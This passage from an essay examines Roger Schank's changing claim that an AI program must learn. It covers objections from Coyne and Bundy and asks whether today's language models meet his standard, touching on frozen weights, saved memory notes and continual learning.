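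The Jim Fixx explanation works the same way. A horse can't be a jogger, so the program has to find something racehorses do that puts the same strain on the heart, which is racing. Schank and Owens conclude that creativity consists of retrieving a pattern that doesn't quite fit and adapting it until it does. The skill is finding near misses, since trying wrong patterns at random would take too long.

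This makes creativity look much less mysterious, and it accounts well for the jokes and the borrowed explanations. It accounts less well for the most creative work on Schank and Owens's scale. Newton may have adapted older ideas, but they don't explain how adaptation produces a whole new framework for understanding motion. Half of their solution is also indexing, which they had already said was an unsolved problem.

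### Coyne's objection

Coyne, in a book on how people think about designing computer systems, objects to the philosophy behind Schank's five features. He places it in the rationalist tradition of Descartes and Leibniz. By listing internal knowledge and world knowledge separately, Schank assumes a thinking self on the inside and a world of objects on the outside. Communication then becomes passing information from one self to another. Schank also assumes that people act by forming a goal, making a plan and carrying it out. Much of what people do, such as moving about an office or being absorbed in a hobby, doesn't feel like that. By Coyne's account, Schank explains such habits by saying the goals and plans are still there but internalised.

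This draws on an argument by Terry Winograd, whose SHRDLU program Schank had criticised, and Fernando Flores. As Coyne summarises their 1986 book *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, they deny that anyone can separate subjective from objective knowledge independently of a situation. They also deny that a single formal notation underlies everything a person knows in a situation, because people invent notations for particular purposes. They argue that people often construct their intentions after the event. A culture full of blueprints and procedures makes it easy to mistake planning for a basic function of the mind.

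The objection to separating internal knowledge from world knowledge is the least damaging. A program that holds a telephone directory differs from one that can also report which cities its directory leaves out, and programmers can build the second without believing in a Cartesian self. Schank may well have believed in one, but the two features don't depend on it.

The argument about notations is stronger, and Schank and Owens had partly conceded it. Their open question about representation was how a program can record an event when the record's future uses are unknown. If Winograd and Flores are right, no single record will serve every use.

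The Yale stories support both sides of the argument about plans. A reader can't make sense of John in the diner without assuming that he wants to make a phone call. A program that understands stories has to attribute goals as readers do, even if people generally invent their intentions after acting. But a theory of how people read about actions doesn't by itself explain how they act. The agent in the hardware store had no plan that involved rope. He bought it because he was standing next to it when the suspect looked round. This is much closer to the behaviour Winograd and Flores describe, and it is the story that Schank and Owens could not handle.

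Schank and Owens could answer that they never offered a theory of the mind. They describe the ten problems as "goals and benchmarks", not as the ultimate definition of AI, and they don't want researchers to work on them directly. They think it is better to write a program that translates or learns to play chess than one that "acts curious", and then to judge the program by how well it deals with the ten problems.

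This answer is a better defense of the ten problems than of the five features, which Schank and Owens call an integral part of intelligence. It also requires a way to score the benchmarks. They suggest measuring progress on inference by how well programs make reasonable inferences, but don't say who decides what is reasonable. Today's language models can explain why John went into the diner, although nobody gave them a script for diners or a procedure for "took". Judged on performance alone, that is a good result on several of the ten problems. But Schank and Owens wanted to avoid programs that perform well without improving anyone's understanding of intelligence, so they would also want to know how the models do it. They decline to rank the problems by importance, although they expect work on learning to inform work on all the others.

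## Must an AI program learn?

In 1983, four years before the essay, Schank wrote that "an AI program that does not learn is no AI program". He defined AI as the science of giving programs the ability "to change themselves for the better" through their own experiences, and said this definition would "disqualify most of its practitioners". It also disqualified most of his own work, since almost none of the Yale programs changed through experience. He thought that even a sophisticated story-reading program loses all credibility if it reads the same story three times in a row and fails "to get mad, bored, or even to notice".

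Schank did not think AI had always required learning, and he admitted that his maxim would have made little sense in the past. Researchers first had to find out what people learn, which is why they had spent so long on representation. By 1983 he thought they knew enough to start working on learning. This is a reasonable view of how a field matures, but it is an odd definition of AI. SAM could have been AI in 1976 and stopped being AI by 1983 without any change to the program, which is the kind of shifting definition Schank had wanted to avoid.

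Schank thought a program should learn by predicting what will happen, noticing when it is wrong, explaining the failure, correcting the rule that caused it, and recognising the situation next time. He wanted the same theory to work for forecasting the weather, playing chess and coaching a football team. He also gave the example of a program that writes editorials, reads the news regularly and changes its opinions as the facts warrant. He thought expert systems should change their rules when the rules fail. He also wanted them to reason from unusual past cases, because experts rely on such cases for the hardest part of their work, and he suggested an automated judge as a good first attempt.

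Schank's definition of learning is much looser than these examples. At one point he says that by "learn" he means "become different as a result of its own actions", and a program that counts its own runs meets that definition. A story-reading program could pass the repeated-story test by keeping a list of headlines.

Requiring change "for the better" is stricter than requiring any change, but what counts as better depends on the task. When Arthur Samuel's draughts program, an early and famous example of machine learning, learned by playing weak opponents, it got better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. A spelling checker that remembers the names its user adds also improves through experience, so by Schank's wording it has a better claim to be AI than SAM, which could answer questions about a newspaper story.

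### Bundy's reply

Bundy wrote that Schank's article held the opinions of four men, and that he agreed with one of them and disagreed with the other three. He only briefly discussed Schank's definition of AI, which requires a program to learn. Anyone who clarifies a vague term may exclude some uses of it, he wrote, but must pay some attention to earlier definitions and to what most people mean by it. Otherwise, he said, we are like Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, whose words mean whatever he wants them to mean. Schank's definition would exclude most earlier AI research, and Bundy asked what people should then call that research.

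Bundy could make sense of the definition only as part of an attempt to build a complete artificial person. Such a person would have to learn because people learn, but it would also have to sing and dance. By that standard, no existing program was AI, and none was likely to be in the next hundred years. Bundy suspected that the same ambition lay behind Schank's call for large integrated systems that carry out a whole real task. He saw some truth in it, but thought researchers also had to study techniques one at a time and find clean ways of combining them.

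Bundy wanted to define mainstream AI as the study of "computational techniques which have the potential for exhibiting intelligent behavior". This was close to a definition of Schank's that he agreed with, which called AI the algorithmic study of processes in every field. Bundy treated knowledge engineering, which makes products, and computational psychology, which tests theories of the mind, as separate subfields that use these techniques. He compared mainstream AI to applied mathematics, which serves both engineers and physicists without being an experimental science. He noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because computational psychologists think the mind itself computes, while nobody thinks a planet calculates its gravitational pull.

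The choice of definition affects which research is worth doing. Schank saw little value in yet another rule-based expert system, while Bundy thought building one could be good research if it revealed something at least mildly surprising about the technique. He gave the example of Max Bramer, who had trouble reimplementing the medical program MYCIN in EMYCIN, the shell derived from it. Bundy complained that people who built such systems usually hid these limitations because they were afraid of losing their doctorates. He also defended the linguistics students Schank had mocked for writing a Transformational Grammar of one more language, since they were finding out what the theory could and couldn't handle.

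Bundy's objection is decisive if Schank was reporting what people meant by "AI" in 1983. But Schank boasted that his definition disqualified his colleagues, so he knew he was not doing that. A definition can also set a field's aim. Wang argues in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that a definition provides the cornerstone of a research paradigm, and proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He accepts that other working definitions have value, even where they are incompatible. Schank could likewise defend his definition as a choice of what to work on, but he would then have to stop telling people with other aims that their programs are not AI.

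Bundy's definition also has a gap, because applying it requires knowing which behaviour is intelligent. But it lets researchers call a partial result AI before anyone has built the whole machine, which is difficult under Schank's definition.

### The softer demand of 1987

Schank reused part of the 1983 article in the 1987 Yale report, which he wrote with Owens. In both texts, the answer to which problems matter most is "All of them are important of course." In the next sentence of the 1983 article, Schank writes that a program that does not learn is not an AI program. In 1987, Schank and Owens write instead that the tasks associated with learning "must pervade and inform work on the other problems". They still think it is time to "demand actual learning of our programs", but they are telling researchers what to work on rather than saying which programs count as AI.

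In Coyne's summary of the essay, learning from experience is part of creativity, along with making new plans, seeing things in a new way and adapting to changes in the environment. Schank and Owens had put learning under world knowledge. In both accounts it is part of one of five features, which do not amount to a definition. The essay also keeps the phrase about the algorithmic study of processes, an opinion Bundy had liked.

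Bundy's complaint about common usage is therefore much weaker against the 1987 position, which still lets the older programs be called AI. His joke about the artificial person fits the five features better than the original definition, because something that talks, knows itself and the world, pursues goals and invents things is much closer to a whole person than something that merely learns. Schank and Owens reduce the problem by allowing a being to lack any one feature and by telling researchers to write programs for concrete tasks.

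Bundy's argument for studying techniques separately still applies. Someone might find a much better way to recognise faces using a program that never changes after it is finished. If the field requires every program to actually learn, that person has to add a learning component that may have nothing to do with the discovery.

### The fourth view of 1991

Schank returned to the strict requirement in *Where's the AI?*, as the last of four views about what AI means. He wrote that intelligence means getting better over time, and that people call a dog "dumb" when it fails to improve on its mistakes. In his words, "Real AI means a machine that learns." He had disqualified most of the field in 1983, and he now accepted that, by this definition, "no one has actually done any AI at all".

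A footnote lists some "interesting attempts", including Kristian Hammond's work on planning and Ross Quinlan's on building decision trees from examples. Schank does not explain why they were only attempts. Hammond's CHEF, a recipe planner that used past failures to avoid new ones, seems to meet the 1983 definition quite well. Perhaps Schank wanted much more general learning, but then he needed to say how general. He had the same difficulty with scaling up.

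Schank makes little use of the strict view in the rest of the article. He says "everything we do is AI" about his institute's software, and he counts SHRDLU as AI although it did not learn in the sense he wanted. He seems to use "AI" both for the learning machine he hopes somebody will eventually build and for the research that might lead to it. This is reasonable, since people do fusion research without having a fusion power station. But only the second meaning helps answer a visitor who asks whether the program on the screen is AI.

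Schank's best 1991 argument for learning is that an expert system copies what a specialist knows at one moment, while the specialist goes on learning from every case. He cites studies in which novice and expert car mechanics used past repairs to work out what might be wrong with a car, and others in which architects and mechanical engineers used old plans when making new designs. This is good evidence that a fixed set of rules leaves out part of expertise and will fall behind what the specialist knows, but it doesn't show that the rules were unintelligent when they were written.

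Amnesia is a more serious problem for the strict view. After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He would reread the same magazines without finding them familiar, which is nearly what Schank's story reader did. But he could hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. He could still learn some manual skills, but nobody judged him intelligent because of them. He had learned a great deal before the operation and could still use it. Someone defending Schank could say that intelligence requires having learned at some time, but that is a weaker requirement than the one he imposed on programs.

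### Watson and chatbots

Schank returned to the subject when IBM advertised Watson, which had won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as a system that could "understand, reason and learn". In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI* (2015), he replied that Watson counted words and had no goals, plans or past experiences to reason from. He contrasted it with case-based reasoning, his approach in the 1980s, in which a computer compares a new situation with old ones and modifies what it knows. *The Call for a Storytelling Computer* (Faggella, 2015) quotes him as saying that human intelligence is "about getting smarter with every interaction". He made similar complaints about chatbots. *Addressing the AI Hype* reprints ten questions that he thought no computer could answer well, including whether a friend who has just ordered pizza will use a knife and fork.

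Most of these complaints are about understanding rather than learning, and language models now handle the pizza question easily. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) says a useful robot servant would have to learn from its mistakes, so that it could respond properly to "Robot, you overcooked that again". But he is more lenient with his own software. He describes one of his programs that, like ASK TOM, finds the right video using labels that people have given it. He calls this program AI but doesn't mention any way in which it learns.

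### Do current systems learn?

Large language models learn during training, when their developers repeatedly adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This fits Schank's 1983 wording closely, because the model changes for the better as a result of its own actions. Bundy's objection that learning was too rare to define AI by largely no longer applies, because most systems now called AI are products of training.

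Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it. If someone gives the model the same story in three separate conversations, and it has no other memory, it will treat the story as new each time. The model has learned far more than SAM did, but it still fails the test Schank set for SAM.

A language model can pass this test if the story appears three times in one conversation, because the earlier copies are still part of its input. It can also follow a correction that the user made several messages earlier. Neither changes the model's weights, and the effect ends with the conversation. Many products therefore save notes, for example that a user is vegetarian or that a certain command failed on a project, and add the relevant ones to the input of later conversations.

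A program that uses case-based reasoning also learns by storing cases and retrieving them later, so Schank would have had trouble dismissing these notes as only a diary. The notes raise Yale's indexing problem again, because a lesson about haircuts will help with steaks only if the system finds it at the right moment. They can also preserve a mistake. For Schank's purposes, the system needs to be able to take a general lesson from a failure. After wrongly predicting that John will order a meal in the diner, it could note that John wanted change, but that would help only with John. A note to check why a person went in before predicting what he will do could help with many other stories.

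A stricter standard is that use should change the model itself. Schank suggests this in the abstract of *Where's the AI?*, where he says that an AI program can change through its dealings with the people who use it. A model's weights can be updated after release, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this. Users may also teach a system the wrong things. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after people on Twitter had got it to post racist messages.

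Developers can also train a later model on records of conversations. People choose which records to use, and the training changes the later model's weights, not those of the model that had the conversations. Whether this meets Schank's learning requirement depends on whether the two models count as one program, a question he had no reason to consider.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) treat learning much as Schank and Owens did in 1987. They define artificial general intelligence by what a well-educated adult can do, and score systems on ten abilities, one of which is storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing memories. They regard a very long input as a workaround for the missing ability, so they would not accept noticing a repeated story within one conversation as a substitute. GPT-5 loses a tenth of the available marks for the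 zero, but on Schank's strict view it could be enough to disqualify the model.
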